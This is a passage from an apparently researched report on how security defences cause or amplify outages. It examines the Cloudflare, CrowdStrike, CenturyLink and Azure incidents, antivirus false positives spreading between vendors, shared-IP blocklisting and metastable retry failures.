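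From about 11:48, when Cloudflare acknowledged the problem, a growing number of customers redirected visitors to their own servers rather than wait for a fix. The social network X did so at around 13:40 and became reachable again, though the network delay measured from Tokyo rose from 1.2 to 112 milliseconds. The fault in one defence led these customers to give up several other Cloudflare defences against bots and other attacks. Krebs on Security (2025) listed questions for companies to ask afterwards, including who had approved emergency changes and whether anyone planned to undo them.

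### Cloudflare, 5 December 2025

Seventeen days later, Cloudflare caused another outage while responding to a critical vulnerability that researchers had disclosed in React, a popular framework for building websites. Cloudflare's firewall held up to 128 kilobytes of each request's contents in memory for inspection. To protect more React users, engineers began raising this limit to one megabyte, according to Cloudflare (2025).

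They released this change gradually, and noticed as they did so that an internal tool for testing firewall rules could not handle the higher limit. Nobody needed the tool then and it did not affect customers' traffic, so they switched it off. For this second change, they used a configuration system that reaches every server within seconds.

The tool relied on a rule with the action "execute", which runs another set of rules. To disable the tool, engineers used a kill switch, which quickly turns off a rule that is causing problems. They followed the standard procedure and had used the switch in earlier incidents, but never on an "execute" rule. The switch correctly skipped the test rules, but the old proxy still tried to process their results, which did not exist, and returned an error to the visitor.

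Cloudflare's change went out at 08:47 UTC and had reached its whole network by 08:48. Automated alerts led the company to declare an incident at 08:50, too late to stop the change from spreading. Engineers reversed it, and service returned to normal at 09:12, after about 25 minutes. The outage affected customers that used both the old proxy and a standard set of firewall rules, who accounted for about 28% of Cloudflare's HTTP (web) traffic.

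Engineers found the cause much faster than in November, probably because they had just made the change themselves. In November, an automatic process had generated the harmful files, and a change to a database with no obvious connection to web traffic had corrupted them.

Running two versions of the proxy also limited the damage. In November the new version crashed while the old one continued to pass traffic, and in December the old version failed because of an error that the new one did not contain. Cloudflare was running both only because it was partway through replacing the old version with the new one. The new version is written in a language that prevents the December error, but once every customer has moved to it, a fault in it can affect them all.

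### CrowdStrike, 19 July 2024

The most damaging of these failures happened more than a year earlier. CrowdStrike's sensor runs partly in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where it can watch everything that happens on a computer and block malicious programs. An error there can crash the whole computer.

In February 2024, CrowdStrike released a version of the sensor that could detect attacks on "named pipes", channels through which Windows programs exchange data. A definition file specified 21 values for each of these detection patterns to compare, but the sensor's code supplied only 20. The mismatch did no harm at first because every pattern had a wildcard, meaning "match anything", in the twenty-first position, so the sensor did not need to look for a value there.

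At 04:09 UTC on 19 July, CrowdStrike released two new patterns, one of which specified what the twenty-first value should be. The next time Windows notified the sensor of relevant activity, the sensor tried to read a twenty-first value from a list of 20. It read whatever lay next in the computer's memory, treated it as the address of some text, and tried to read from that address. The address was invalid, so Windows crashed.

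Several checks had missed the mismatch.

- The software that builds the sensor did not compare the number of values in the definition with the number in the code.
- All 12 automated test cases used a wildcard in the twenty-first position.
- A stress test in March used a pattern designed to match any value, so it did not expose the fault either.
- Four earlier releases of patterns worked normally because none of them used the twenty-first value.
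- The validator checked the July patterns against the definition file, and so assumed that the sensor would supply 21 values.
- The sensor did not check that an item existed before reading it.

The tests and the earlier releases all left the same field unused, so they were not independent safeguards, and their success added little evidence that the update was safe. The validator shared an error with the patterns it was checking, much as two detectors trained on the same examples can make the same mistake.

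CrowdStrike withdrew the faulty content at 05:27, after 78 minutes. Computers that had been offline throughout that period were unaffected, as were those with sensors older than the February version. Customers could normally choose to run an older sensor, but they had no such choice over content. Withdrawing the content did not repair computers that had already crashed. Staff generally had to work on each one by hand, according to *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully, Rao and colleagues, 2025). By 29 July, the number of Windows sensors online was back to about 99% of its level before the update.

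### Damage and losses

Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the update had affected 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. The update still caused widespread disruption because many companies that run critical services use CrowdStrike. The same number of crashed home computers would probably have caused far less disruption, so a count of machines is a poor measure of whether a failure is systemic.

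Some of the best direct measurements come from hospitals. Tully and colleagues were already scanning hospitals' internet-facing systems to detect ransomware attacks. On 19 July they found disruptions at 759 (34%) of the 2,232 US hospitals for which they had data. They identified 1,098 disrupted services, 239 of them directly relevant to patients, including access to medical records and scans and some systems for monitoring unborn babies. Most hospitals recovered within six hours, but about 8% of those with measured recovery times took more than 48 hours.

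These figures show which systems stopped responding, but not how many patients were harmed. They may overstate CrowdStrike's effects, because the researchers counted a hospital as disrupted when its number of responding systems moved at least two standard deviations from normal, which will happen at some hospitals on an ordinary day. They may also understate the effects, because scans from outside a hospital cannot detect the failure of computers that are reachable only from inside it.

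The best-known estimate of the financial losses comes from a model. Parametrix's *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024), published five days after the outage, estimated direct losses for the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft. Losses averaged $44 million per company, ranging from $6 million for manufacturers to $143 million for airlines. The Society of Actuaries' *CrowdStrike Disruption* lists the losses by sector, including $1.94 billion for health care, $1.15 billion for finance and $0.86 billion for air travel. The estimate excludes smaller companies, public services and companies outside the United States, so worldwide losses were presumably higher.

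Most of this loss stayed with the companies that suffered it. Parametrix, which sells insurance against such outages, expected cyber policies to cover no more than 10–20% of it, and Gorelick (2024) reported that two other insurance-industry firms also expected most losses to be uninsured. CrowdStrike offered its customers about $60 million in credits, roughly 1% of the Parametrix figure. Disputes have continued for years. One insurer told a federal court it owed United Airlines nothing because others had already compensated the airline in full, according to Law360's *United's CrowdStrike Losses Not Covered, Cyber Insurer Says*.

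### What vendors changed

CrowdStrike corrected the number of values and added the missing checks within weeks. Its vice president Adam Meyers told Congress that it had also begun releasing content updates to progressively larger groups of machines, according to SecurityWeek. In CRN's *CrowdStrike Exec*, Meyers described the new policy as "treating the content updates as code".

Customers can now also set different update schedules for test machines, office computers and critical systems, or keep a machine on a particular version of the content. However, delaying an update until it has been tested on other machines also delays protection against new attacks. CrowdStrike's *One Year Later* (2025) adds that the sensor can detect when a computer is crashing repeatedly and switch it to a safe mode. This addresses the need for manual repairs, which had made the outage so long.

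*The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025) says that security companies in Microsoft's partner programme must release updates gradually and monitor the effects. Microsoft says it does the same with its own monthly Defender updates, which go first to volunteers and then to between 10% and 100% of other users. Cloudflare continued to send many settings everywhere at once until its own outages in 2025, and has since extended staged releases to those settings.

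### Whether the detection models were at fault

None of the outages described here began with a detector mistaking harmless activity for an attack. They differ in this from the failure that people naturally worry about with AI-based defence, in which a weakness in a widely used model causes widespread failure.

A more accurate detection model would have prevented none of these failures. In Cloudflare's November outage, the new proxy crashed before the model could score visitors, and the old one gave them all a meaningless zero. The December outage involved firewall rules and a testing tool, not a model. CrowdStrike's faulty content consisted of behavioural patterns that the company describes as "separate and distinct" from the AI in its sensor. The rule that overloaded Cloudflare in 2019 was a text pattern, and its matches had no effect on traffic.

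The faults lay in the software that prepared, checked, distributed or read the content. Cloudflare concluded that its two outages in 2025 shared "code that assumed inputs would always be valid". CrowdStrike's sensor was built on a similar assumption. In each case the vendor produced the input itself, which may explain why its developers trusted it. After the November outage, Cloudflare decided to check its own configuration files as strictly as data from users.

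Machine learning still contributed indirectly to the November outage. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) describes the harmful change as an automatic update to the bot classifier, which the company constantly updates to keep up with attackers. A vendor whose model needs new data every few minutes has a reason to build a fast channel with few checks. But the speed of the channel is a better guide to the danger than whether the content involves a model. At CrowdStrike, the machine-learning models shipped with the sensor in slower, staged releases, while patterns written by engineers went to everyone at once.

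The same channels could also spread a model's mistakes. In November, Cloudflare's old proxy mistakenly gave every visitor a score of zero, so customers' own rules blocked real visitors. A badly trained model that gave ordinary visitors very low scores would have had much the same effect. Microsoft's Safe Links error, which blocked Google links for users in many companies, is closer to a real case of a model's mistake spreading, but it did not stop whole computers or websites.

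The record may underrepresent mistakes made by shared models. A crash is obvious because it affects every request or machine, and vendors often publish a detailed explanation. If a shared model wrongly blocked one visitor in a hundred, each website might see only a few complaints and blame its own settings. The known outages show that a widespread failure can occur without a model weakness, but not that such weaknesses are harmless. They also show that testing a model's accuracy leaves out the software that has caused the largest failures so far.

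## Defensive actions that harm other organisations

In the Cloudflare and CrowdStrike outages, the vendor's fault reached each customer directly. Damage can also spread between organisations through their defences. In this contagion through defence, organisation A acts to protect itself, and organisation B's systems react to the disturbance this causes.

For a defensive action by organisation A to spread harm through organisation B, the two need a link, such as a data feed, a network connection or an address that both rely on. A's action must also affect B through that link. Isolating an office laptop rarely affects anyone outside A, but publishing the web address that the laptop contacted might. Finally, B must react in a way that passes the harm on, or the failure stops at B.

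Suppose a bank's email filter mistakes a payroll company's website for a phishing page, which imitates a real site to steal passwords. The filter reports the address to a shared feed. An internet provider that subscribes to the feed blocks the address, and staff at hundreds of other firms cannot open their payslips. If the company that hosts the payroll site also acts on the feed, it may take the site down for everyone, including people whose providers do not use the feed.

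### Copied antivirus verdicts

Antivirus vendors have long looked at one another's verdicts. VirusTotal, a website that scans submitted files with dozens of antivirus engines, shows anyone which engines class a file as malicious. A German computer magazine used it to test whether vendors copied each other. The magazine created a harmless file, asked the antivirus company Kaspersky to add a false detection for it, and uploaded the file to VirusTotal. Some months later, more than 20 scanners there flagged it, according to *On the way to better testing*, published on Kaspersky's research site, Securelist.

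Kaspersky repeated the test in 2010 with 20 harmless files, ten of which it falsely marked as malware. Over the next few days it uploaded all 20 to VirusTotal. After ten days, other companies were flagging all ten marked files, with as many as 14 flagging the same one.

Kaspersky conceded that some of these detections probably came from aggressive heuristics, rules of thumb that flag a file because it looks unusual. The ten unmarked files could have shown how many did, but Securelist reports no result for them. The experiment also disrupted no real program, because the files were of no use to anyone, as Kaspersky Lab (2015) pointed out. Panda Security, a competitor, accepted that false positives spread from one vendor to the next but called this an industry-wide problem to which Kaspersky was not immune.

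Vendors had a commercial reason to copy each other's detections. Magazines ranked products on collections of up to a million files, far too many to check by hand, so testers often relied on the verdicts of several scanners to decide which files were malicious. A vendor that correctly passed a harmless file could lose marks because other scanners had flagged it. In Securelist's *Cascading false positives*, researchers from Kaspersky and its competitor ESET jointly called for tests with fewer files and better checks on each.

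*Measuring and Modeling the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines* (Zhu, Shi and colleagues, 2020) studied the same behaviour on a much larger scale. The researchers chose 14,423 Windows program files that users first submitted to VirusTotal on 31 August 2018. About half had a malicious verdict from at least one engine that day, and the rest had none. For the next 13 months, they had VirusTotal rescan every file daily and recorded the verdicts of 65 engines.

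Sixteen of the engines fell into five groups whose verdicts nearly matched. The largest group contained six engines, including BitDefender, ESET and GData, and any two of them gave almost identical sequences of verdicts for about 98% of the files. Some agreement was to be expected, since every engine had passed half the files on the first day, but the other 49 engines did not match each other so closely. Three of the groups paired engines with business ties, such as ZoneAlarm and Kaspersky, whose engine ZoneAlarm uses. When two products make the same mistake because they contain the same engine, it is a common-mode failure rather than contagion.

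If one engine changed its verdict on a file and another made the same change within seven days, Zhu and colleagues counted the second engine as influenced by the first. For each pair of engines, they calculated the share of one engine's changes that the other followed. AegisLab, Arcabit, Comodo and F-Secure followed many others, but no single engine led them all. Influence was generally weak when the first engine had already held its verdict for a week.

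The order of events does not prove copying, because two vendors may receive the same new evidence a day apart or use the same bad rule. In a separate test, Zhu and colleagues scrambled the code of 80 harmless programs, as companies often do to protect their products from imitators, and then submitted them. About three quarters of the engines raised false alarms, and about a quarter flagged more than 70% of the files. Each engine could have made this mistake independently by treating scrambled code as a sign of malware.

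Verdicts on web addresses show a similar pattern. *A Large Scale Study and Classification of VirusTotal Reports* (Choo, Nabeel and colleagues, 2022) analysed the verdicts of 95 scanners on 1.577 billion addresses between July 2019 and January 2022. Among scanners that detected phishing pages, 27% had highly correlated detections, compared with 5% for pages that distribute malware. Webroot always detected phishing pages before alphaMountain.ai, but their verdicts otherwise followed a similar pattern. Some scanners kept their verdict after a page had ceased to exist, so a vendor that corrects a mistake cannot assume that others will do the same.

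Copied mistakes can also enter the data used to train new detectors. Researchers often use VirusTotal's verdicts to label files for training and testing. In 50 of the 93 papers whose labelling method Zhu and colleagues could identify, a file counted as malicious if even one engine flagged it.

### How far shared indicators travel

Vendors also exchange indicators, which are the addresses, domain names and file fingerprints that help others recognise an attack. In *Actively Understanding the Dynamics and Risks of the Threat Intelligence Ecosystem*, Galloway, Chang and colleagues (2026) traced this exchange with harmless programs that behaved suspiciously, for instance by appearing to record keystrokes. They submitted one program to each of 30 security vendors. Whenever someone ran a program, it contacted a web address unique to that run and left behind a modified copy of itself. The web address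 that the copy contacted when run contained a record of the earlier runs, so the researchers could work out which vendor had passed a file to which.

About two thirds of the vendors analysed the program, but only 17% shared what they extracted from it. Four central vendors did much of the redistribution. Sometimes one vendor passed a file to a second, which ran it and sent back the copy it produced. About half of all runs took place more than three days after submission, mainly because of such resubmissions. Agreement among several vendors may therefore be one judgement counted several times, and Galloway and colleagues warn of an "illusion of consensus".

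Other measurements suggest that most errors would appear on only one list. *Is Protective DNS Blocking the Wild West?* (Plonka, Palacio and Perouli, 2025) compared three free lists of dangerous domain names in June 2025 and found only 665 names on all three. It also examined a week of traffic on a research and education network, where users looked up 1.79 million different names. The list with the most matches contained 2,907 of these names, and none was on all three lists. Sometimes one list's curators blocked a popular domain that another's deliberately left open.

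Paid feeds may overlap just as little. *A Case-Control Measurement Study of OSINT Source Effectiveness for Critical Infrastructure Defense* (2026) cites Bouwman and colleagues, who compared two leading vendors and found an overlap of only 2.5–4.0% on the attackers that the vendors tracked.

Low overlap between blocklists makes errors less likely to spread between them, but it does not protect subscribers to a popular list from errors in that list. *Reduce the effects of NAT for your IP blocklists* (2020), published by APNIC, which allocates internet addresses in the Asia-Pacific region, describes a survey of 65 network operators. Of these, 85% relied on external blocklists and 59% used blocklists to block traffic directly. Another use, reported by 35%, was to divert traffic to more sophisticated systems, where a mistaken listing can be noticed before it cuts anyone off.

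### Cutting off a compromised partner

Organisations also protect themselves by disconnecting from a partner or supplier that attackers have broken into, or by shutting down their own systems before an attack can spread. The firm that disconnects avoids infection, but people who depend on the connection may suffer much of the harm.

Organisations have disconnected or shut down systems to defend themselves since the early years of the internet. In 1988 the Morris worm, a program that copied itself from computer to computer, spread much faster than intended because of a programming error, and Forscey and colleagues recount that important institutions disconnected from the internet. In 2020, after attackers compromised SolarWinds' network-management software, several US federal agencies immediately shut down the systems that used it. ESRB's *Mitigating systemic cyber risk* (2022) notes that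 the software was often not considered critical to the agencies' work, which probably limited the harm to others.

The 2021 Colonial Pipeline shutdown is a clearer example of harm to outsiders. After a ransomware attack, the company shut down pipelines that supplied fuel to the US East Coast. The company's response, rather than the ransomware, directly stopped the fuel. The effect on fuel distribution was brief, but Forscey and colleagues observe that most of the losses fell on others further down the supply chain, who were probably uninsured.

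People decided to disconnect in all three cases. The cases are good evidence that a protective shutdown can harm other organisations, but not that automated defences have caused harm in this way. Managers can telephone a partner before cutting the link, stagger the disconnection, or keep the most important service running.

In a hypothetical example, 300 banks connect to one payments company, and each bank's software automatically cuts the link if a rating service estimates a more than 50% chance that attackers have compromised the company. If the estimate rises from 49% to 51%, all 300 banks disconnect within minutes, so a small error in one rating can stop payments for customers of every bank. If the banks used different evidence or thresholds, some would stay connected for longer.

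The ESRB warned that public authorities, too, might undermine one another's response to a cyber incident if they acted without coordination, which could reduce confidence in the financial system and so amplify the shock. It proposed a European framework for coordinating them. The same document noted that no cyber incident had yet impaired financial stability.

### Blocking an address that many people share

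Blocking a shared internet address cuts off innocent users along with the attacker. Internet providers share addresses among customers because IPv4, the older address format, is still widely used but allows only about 4.3 billion addresses. One address can serve hundreds or even thousands of people, according to *One IP address, many users* (Giotsas and Fayed, Cloudflare blog).

Hsu, Pearce and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Characterizing Massively Shared IP Addresses*, identified such addresses by how their traffic varies over the day. One household uses the internet erratically, but the combined traffic of many households rises and falls smoothly. They looked for this smooth pattern in a week of records from July 2025, from a large network of servers that delivers websites worldwide. Fewer than 2% of active IPv4 addresses fitted the pattern, but those addresses sent more than 40%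 of the traffic.

If false alarms arise in proportion to traffic, about two in five mistaken blocks will hit a heavily shared address, compared with less than 2% if every address were equally likely to be blocked. Hsu and colleagues traced 14% of the heavily shared addresses' traffic to cloud companies rather than internet providers, largely because proxy services relay many people's traffic through rented servers. The proportion of IPv4 traffic carried by heavily shared addresses grew steadily between January 2024 and October 2025.

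Cloudflare's measurements show that people behind shared addresses already face more restrictions. Giotsas (2025) reported that addresses shared by an internet provider's customers were three times as likely as others to face rate limits, which cap the number of requests that an address may send. Both groups had similar bot scores from Cloudflare's model, so the scores gave little reason to treat them differently.

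The likely explanation is volume, since the shared addresses sent proportionally 16 times as many requests. Suppose a website allows each address 1,000 requests a minute. A household that sends 20 will never reach the limit, but 100 such households sharing one address will exceed it together, though none has done anything unusual. Giotsas found the highest proportions of shared addresses in Africa and in Central and South-East Asia, so a limit that is the same for every address burdens these regions much more than others.

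Blocklists can also harm legitimate users who share an address with an attacker or are later assigned it. *Quantifying the Impact of Blocklisting in the Age of Address Reuse* (Ramanathan, Hossain and colleagues, 2020) examined 151 public lists and found that 53–60% of them contained addresses that more than one user shared or held in turn. It estimated that a listing could affect up to 78 legitimate users, for up to 44 days. These figures are maximums for potential harm, and the actual effect depends on how many websites and networks use the list. Blocked users are usually advised to obtain a new address, but APNIC points out that some may be unable to get one or to afford it.

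This kind of harm usually ends with the blocked user and doesn't set off the further reactions that would make it contagion. It could spread if blocked users switched to a VPN, a service that relays their traffic through its own addresses, because many defences distrust those addresses too. A network could also pass its block on to other networks through Flowspec, an extension of the internet's routing protocol that distributes traffic-filtering rules to many routers at once.

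### Have automated defences set one another off?

A full cascade would involve automated defences at several independently owned organisations, with each reacting to the one before. None of the incidents or experiments described so far meets this definition, but one of the files that Galloway and colleagues tracked came close.

The researchers submitted the file to one vendor, and a second vendor obtained and ran the copy it produced. A later copy went back to the first vendor and into a public collection of files. After about ten days, the domain the file contacted appeared on a blocklist. About a day later, the registrar through which the researchers had registered the domain suspended it and publicly gave the blocklist as the reason.

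At least four organisations took part, and the registrar's statement is unusually direct evidence that one defensive action led to another. But the researchers had designed the file to arouse suspicion, nobody else used the domain, and a person may have approved the suspension. The registrar did not need wide agreement among vendors to suspend the domain. Galloway and colleagues found no significant relationship between how many scanners flagged an address and whether anyone blocked or suspended it, although their experiments covered only nine domains.

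Vendors told the researchers about a shorter chain that arises in ordinary work. To study malware, a vendor runs it on a test machine with internet access, and some malware then attacks other networks. Those networks may blocklist the vendor's address, which the vendor can have difficulty replacing. They correctly identify the address as the source of an attack, but the attack was a side effect of the vendor's own defensive work.

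Longer cascades may be rare. Most vendors in the experiment shared nothing, and only two of the 30 contributed to a suspension. Sharing often took hours or days, which gave people time to notice a mistake. As an invented example, if each organisation passed on one in six wrong verdicts, only one in 216 would be passed on three times. Vendors issue so many verdicts that even this rate could produce regular cascades, but most would concern files or addresses that few people use. Whether a cascade dies out or grows also depends on how many organisations receive each verdict, which researchers can study with mathematical models of contagion.

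The other possibility is that cascades happen but go unreported. Each organisation sees little beyond the step before its own. Galloway and colleagues could reconstruct the path only because they had written each file's history into the address it contacted, and they found that vendors often lose track of which file produced which. Companies may also prefer to keep their mistakes private. When antivirus products wrongly flagged legitimate programs, including the Steam games client, the affected companies discussed the incident at a closed-door meeting, according to Security Affairs. Kaspersky described the incident as a coordinated attack.

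Which explanation is more convincing depends on the size of the cascade. Customers and engineers would notice a chain that stopped a major service, so large cascades are unlikely to be both common and unknown. But if a chain made a small firm's website unreachable for a week, the firm might find only an unexplained entry on a blocklist. To identify the cause, it would need a record of where the entry came from. Plonka and colleagues found that such records were largely missing from both free lists and commercial products.

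## Defences that prolong or worsen a failure

Most mistaken blocks stop doing harm when somebody removes them, but a feedback loop can keep the harm going, as with the hospital accounts that kept locking after staff had released the pharmacy server.

Engineers have given such loops many names, including retry storms and death spirals. *Metastable failures in distributed systems* (Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues, 2021) grouped them as metastable failures, in which an overload keeps itself going after its original trigger has gone. The computers are busy but finish very little useful work.

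*Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes three conditions. A stable system recovers from any temporary overload. A vulnerable system normally works just as well, but a large or long enough disturbance can push it into the third condition, metastable failure. The disturbance can be a rise in load or a fall in capacity. A security response can cause either, since isolating servers removes capacity and rerouting traffic adds load elsewhere.

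### How an overload outlives its trigger

Suppose a booking website can handle 1,000 requests a second and normally receives 700. The programs that use it abandon a request after two seconds without an answer and retry up to twice. An automated response then misclassifies a routine software update as an attack and isolates half of the website's servers, which cuts its capacity to 500 requests a second.

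The website now falls behind by 200 requests a second. After five seconds, 1,000 requests are waiting and each new one faces a two-second delay, so programs begin to time out and retry. Each original request soon becomes three, which raises the load from 700 to 2,100 requests a second. By the end of the first minute, the backlog has reached about 85,000 requests.

Staff then notice the false alarm and release the isolated servers. Capacity returns to 1,000 requests a second, which was enough a minute earlier, but 2,100 a second are still arriving, so the backlog grows by 1,100 a second and the outage continues.

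The website fails because it works through the queue in order and uses its capacity on requests whose senders have already given up. Retries alone would not make it fail, because it can process 1,000 requests a second and needs to answer only 700 a second in time. If the isolation had lasted only two seconds, 400 requests would have been waiting, no program would have given up, and the restored servers would have cleared the queue in little more than a second.

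In the model of Huang and colleagues, a system cannot suffer a metastable failure if its normal load is below a stable threshold:

stable threshold = normal capacity / (w<sub>L</sub> × w<sub>C</sub>)

Here w<sub>L</sub> is the largest factor by which the feedback can multiply the load, and w<sub>C</sub> is the largest factor by which it can divide the capacity. Retries can triple the load on the booking website. If overload does not slow the servers, the threshold is therefore 1,000 / (3 × 1), or about 333 requests a second, and the website is vulnerable at 700. If overload also halved the servers' speed, the threshold would fall to about 167.

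Staying below the threshold is expensive, because the booking company would have to leave two thirds of its capacity idle. Huang and colleagues observe that operators knowingly run vulnerable systems to avoid this expense. Huang and colleagues also describe a database cluster that normally ran at 10–30% of capacity and recovered by itself from a severe overload once the trigger was gone.

They also searched hundreds of public incident reports for metastable failures. Including a case from inside Twitter, they found 22 at 11 organisations, among them at least four of the 15 major outages at Amazon Web Services in the previous decade. The longest failure lasted over three days. Retries sustained more than half of the failures by adding requests. At Twitter, the loop reduced capacity instead. Long queues filled the servers' memory, so the software spent more time freeing memory, which made the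 queues longer.

The survey is good evidence that such failures happen and are often severe, but it cannot show how common they are, because companies mostly publish reports on their worst outages. Many reports were also vague, so the researchers had to judge whether a loop had been present. The survey does not identify any of its listed triggers as a security response, although a category such as "config change" could include one.

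More recently, Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026) questioned in *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* whether overload is the right way to define the problem. They simulated a server that could process 35 requests per time step and received 30, with clients that retried every four steps without limit. The server recovered after a small surge, but after a larger one the backlog kept growing even though the surge had ended.

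They trace the failure to components that disturb one another as each tries to restore its own normal state. Clients retry because they have no answer, and their retries make the server answer late. On this view, a metastable failure need not involve overload. At a large commercial gaming platform, for example, the number of active servers in a data centre kept swinging up and down. The hospital lockouts fit this broader definition better than the older one, since no computer there is short of capacity.

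The right repair depends on the cause. If the problem is overload, staff should cut traffic, as they did in more than half of the incidents Huang and colleagues studied. Farahbakhsh and colleagues argue that the server in their simulation could avoid the failure by answering original requests before retries, without refusing service to anyone.

*Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) combines queueing theory, simulation and test copies of a service to predict when the service is vulnerable to metastable failure. To make such predictions, engineers need to know which feedback loops exist. These loops are harder to identify in security software, because a single loop may run through a detector, a router and a customer's retry settings, which different people manage.

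### Cloudflare, 3 March 2013

Cloudflare's outage of 3 March 2013 began with the defence of a single customer. The company ran 23 data centres in 14 countries at the time. An attacker was flooding the customer's DNS servers, which translate website names into internet addresses. An internal tool profiled the attack and reported that its packets were between 99,971 and 99,985 bytes long, according to *Today's Outage Post Mortem* by Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince.

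No such packets could have been on the network, because Cloudflare limited packets to 4,470 bytes. Packets on the internet average 500–600 bytes. A member of the operations team nevertheless followed normal practice and turned the tool's output into a rule for routers to drop packets of that size. Flowspec then sent the rule to the company's routers around the world.

No packet could match the rule, so it should have done nothing, but the routers that received it used up all their memory and crashed. At 09:47 UTC, every website on Cloudflare's network became unreachable, along with Cloudflare's own.

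Two automatic precautions then hindered the recovery. The first was a monitoring program that restarted crashed routers. It worked in a few places, but many routers had crashed in a way that kept them from restarting, and engineers could not reach them remotely. The second precaution redirected traffic from a lost data centre to the next nearest one. Cloudflare relied on this whenever it took a site offline for an upgrade. With almost every site down, the few that came back received the whole network's traffic and failed again. If three of the 23 had returned and shared the load evenly, each would have received nearly eight times its usual traffic.

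Engineers found the rule by logging in to the routers they could still reach. They removed it and asked staff at the other data centres by telephone to restart the routers by hand. Service began to return within about 30 minutes and was fully restored by 10:49, just over an hour after the crash.

Sites failed again because they were overloaded, which resembles a metastable failure. Prince does not say whether any site failed this way after engineers had removed the rule, so it is unclear whether the overload could have outlasted its trigger.

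Software profiled the attack, distributed the rule and restarted the routers, but the rule was approved by a person, who could have noticed that the packet sizes were more than 22 times the network's maximum. However, an operator approving a block mainly needs to know whether it will stop legitimate traffic, and a rule that matches nothing looks safe by that test. Cloudflare's tests before its 2019 outage had a similar gap.

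Prince said Cloudflare would look for ways to send each rule only to the data centres that needed it. By 2020, the company had stopped using Flowspec.

### CenturyLink, 30 August 2020

Seven years later, on 30 August 2020, a faulty Flowspec rule disabled much of the network of CenturyLink, one of the world's largest internet carriers, for about five hours. The rule interfered with the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP), which routers use to share which addresses they can reach. In an analysis published the same day, Prince (2020) reported a 3.5% fall in worldwide traffic, nearly all of it from CenturyLink's internet customers in the United States.

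In a public statement reproduced in Qrator's *(Yet another one) CenturyLink BGP incident and the blinking Internet* (2020), CenturyLink said that an "offending flowspec announcement" had prevented routers from establishing BGP connections, and that engineers restored service by blocking that announcement across the whole network. According to Medina and Kesavan's *CenturyLink / Level 3 Outage Analysis* (2020), the company told its customers that one of them had asked it to block traffic from a single address. The rule went out with wildcards, which match any value, instead of that address, and the filters that should have caught the error failed.

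This explains how the outage began but not why the network stayed unstable. The volume of BGP updates across the internet rose from its usual 1.5–2 megabytes every 15 minutes to more than 26 megabytes, and it stayed high throughout the outage. If the routers had only stopped exchanging BGP messages, the route changes would have died away after an initial burst. Prince proposed a loop that could explain why they continued.

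1. A router connects to its neighbours and works through a long list of updates.
2. Near the end of the list it reaches the faulty rule, applies it and so blocks BGP traffic.
3. Its connections drop, and it no longer receives the rule.
4. With nothing to block BGP, the router reconnects and starts on the list again.

Medina and Kesavan also inferred a loop. They saw CenturyLink's routes change in rapid bursts at regular intervals during the outage, which supports the hypothesis, but outside measurements cannot show what happened within the routers. Qrator declined to speculate on the mechanism.

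| Part of the story | Basis |
|---|---|
| A Flowspec rule prevented BGP connections, and blocking the rule restored service | CenturyLink's public statement |
| The rule contained wildcards instead of one address, and filters failed to stop it | CenturyLink's explanation to customers, as Medina and Kesavan report it |
| BGP updates rose at least thirteenfold and stayed high | Measurements from outside CenturyLink |
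| Routers repeatedly reconnected, received the rule and dropped out | Inference by Prince and by Medina and Kesavan |
| The flood of updates made it hard for engineers to log in to their own routers | Speculation by Prince |

If the hypothesis is right, every router responded in sensible, ordinary ways, reconnecting after a lost connection and dropping a rule when its source disappeared. Together, these responses kept the network from settling, much as Farahbakhsh and colleagues describe. The failure would still not be metastable in the older sense, because the faulty rule that triggered it was still in circulation, and routers received it again each time they reconnected.

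The timing fits this interpretation. Engineers identified the rule at about 14:00 UTC, nearly four hours after the outage began, according to BTW Media. They blocked it at 14:14, and the network was stable by 15:10. Removing the rule worked, though not instantly, and most of the outage had passed before anyone found it. Shortly before that, CenturyLink had asked another carrier, Telia, to disconnect from its network, which would have reduced the number of updates CenturyLink's routers had to process.

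For other organisations, a second fault may have been worse. When a carrier fails, its customers normally withdraw their routes from it so that traffic takes another path. CenturyLink's routers kept advertising routes after customers had withdrawn them, which drew traffic into a network that could not deliver it. The restaurant-booking service OpenTable lost much of its traffic throughout the outage. GoToMeeting, a video-conferencing service, brought in a backup carrier and suffered little, partly because other networks happened to prefer the new route.

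Bush (2020) complained on a mailing list for network engineers that CenturyLink's formal report omitted these stuck routes, which Bush considered the more damaging problem. In a message that Lewis (2020) quotes, Warren Kumari called the public explanation incomplete because it left out the cause of the continuing flood of updates.

An automated response on the same day reduced the damage. Within seconds of the first errors, Cloudflare's software began to move traffic from CenturyLink to other carriers, and by 10:11 it had disabled the CenturyLink connection in 48 cities. Errors halved at once, then fell to about a quarter of their peak. Before each move, the software checked how much spare capacity the other carriers had, which slowed the switch in some places but avoided overloading them. In Cloudflare's 2013 outage, the method for redistributing traffic had sent it to the nearest working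 site, whether or not that site had the capacity for it.

### Microsoft Azure, 30 July 2024

People helped create the rule in both Flowspec outages, but Microsoft's outage of 30 July 2024 followed a response that software started automatically. The outage affected Azure Front Door, a network that delivers websites and directs visitors to them, and the services that depend on it. Starbucks customers could not order through the company's app, and the UK's courts service reported problems, according to ABC News' *Microsoft says that a cyberattack triggered the hours-long outage impacting Azure customers*.

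A distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack, in which many machines flood a service with traffic, triggered an Azure outage. Microsoft at first said that an error in implementing its defences had "amplified the impact of the attack rather than mitigating it", according to a statement quoted in The Stack's *A DDoS attack triggered Azure outage* (2024).

Microsoft's later review considerably changed its preliminary account, which is reproduced in Workspot's *Azure Network Infrastructure* (2024), a notice from one of the affected customers. According to the review, the attack lasted from 10:15 to 10:45 UTC, and the automatic defence stopped it with little effect on customers. The outage began an hour later, at 11:45, while the defence was switching itself off.

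During an attack, Microsoft sends traffic for Front Door through a protection system that filters it, and software restores the direct routes afterwards. After one attack, the software could not restore them at a site in Europe because a local power cut had disrupted the system that controls the routes, so European traffic continued to pass through the filters. Microsoft says this would have done no harm by itself. But an unrelated configuration error, unnoticed until then, also sent traffic from outside Europe to the European filters, and the combined traffic congested them. Customers in several regions saw delays and failed connections.

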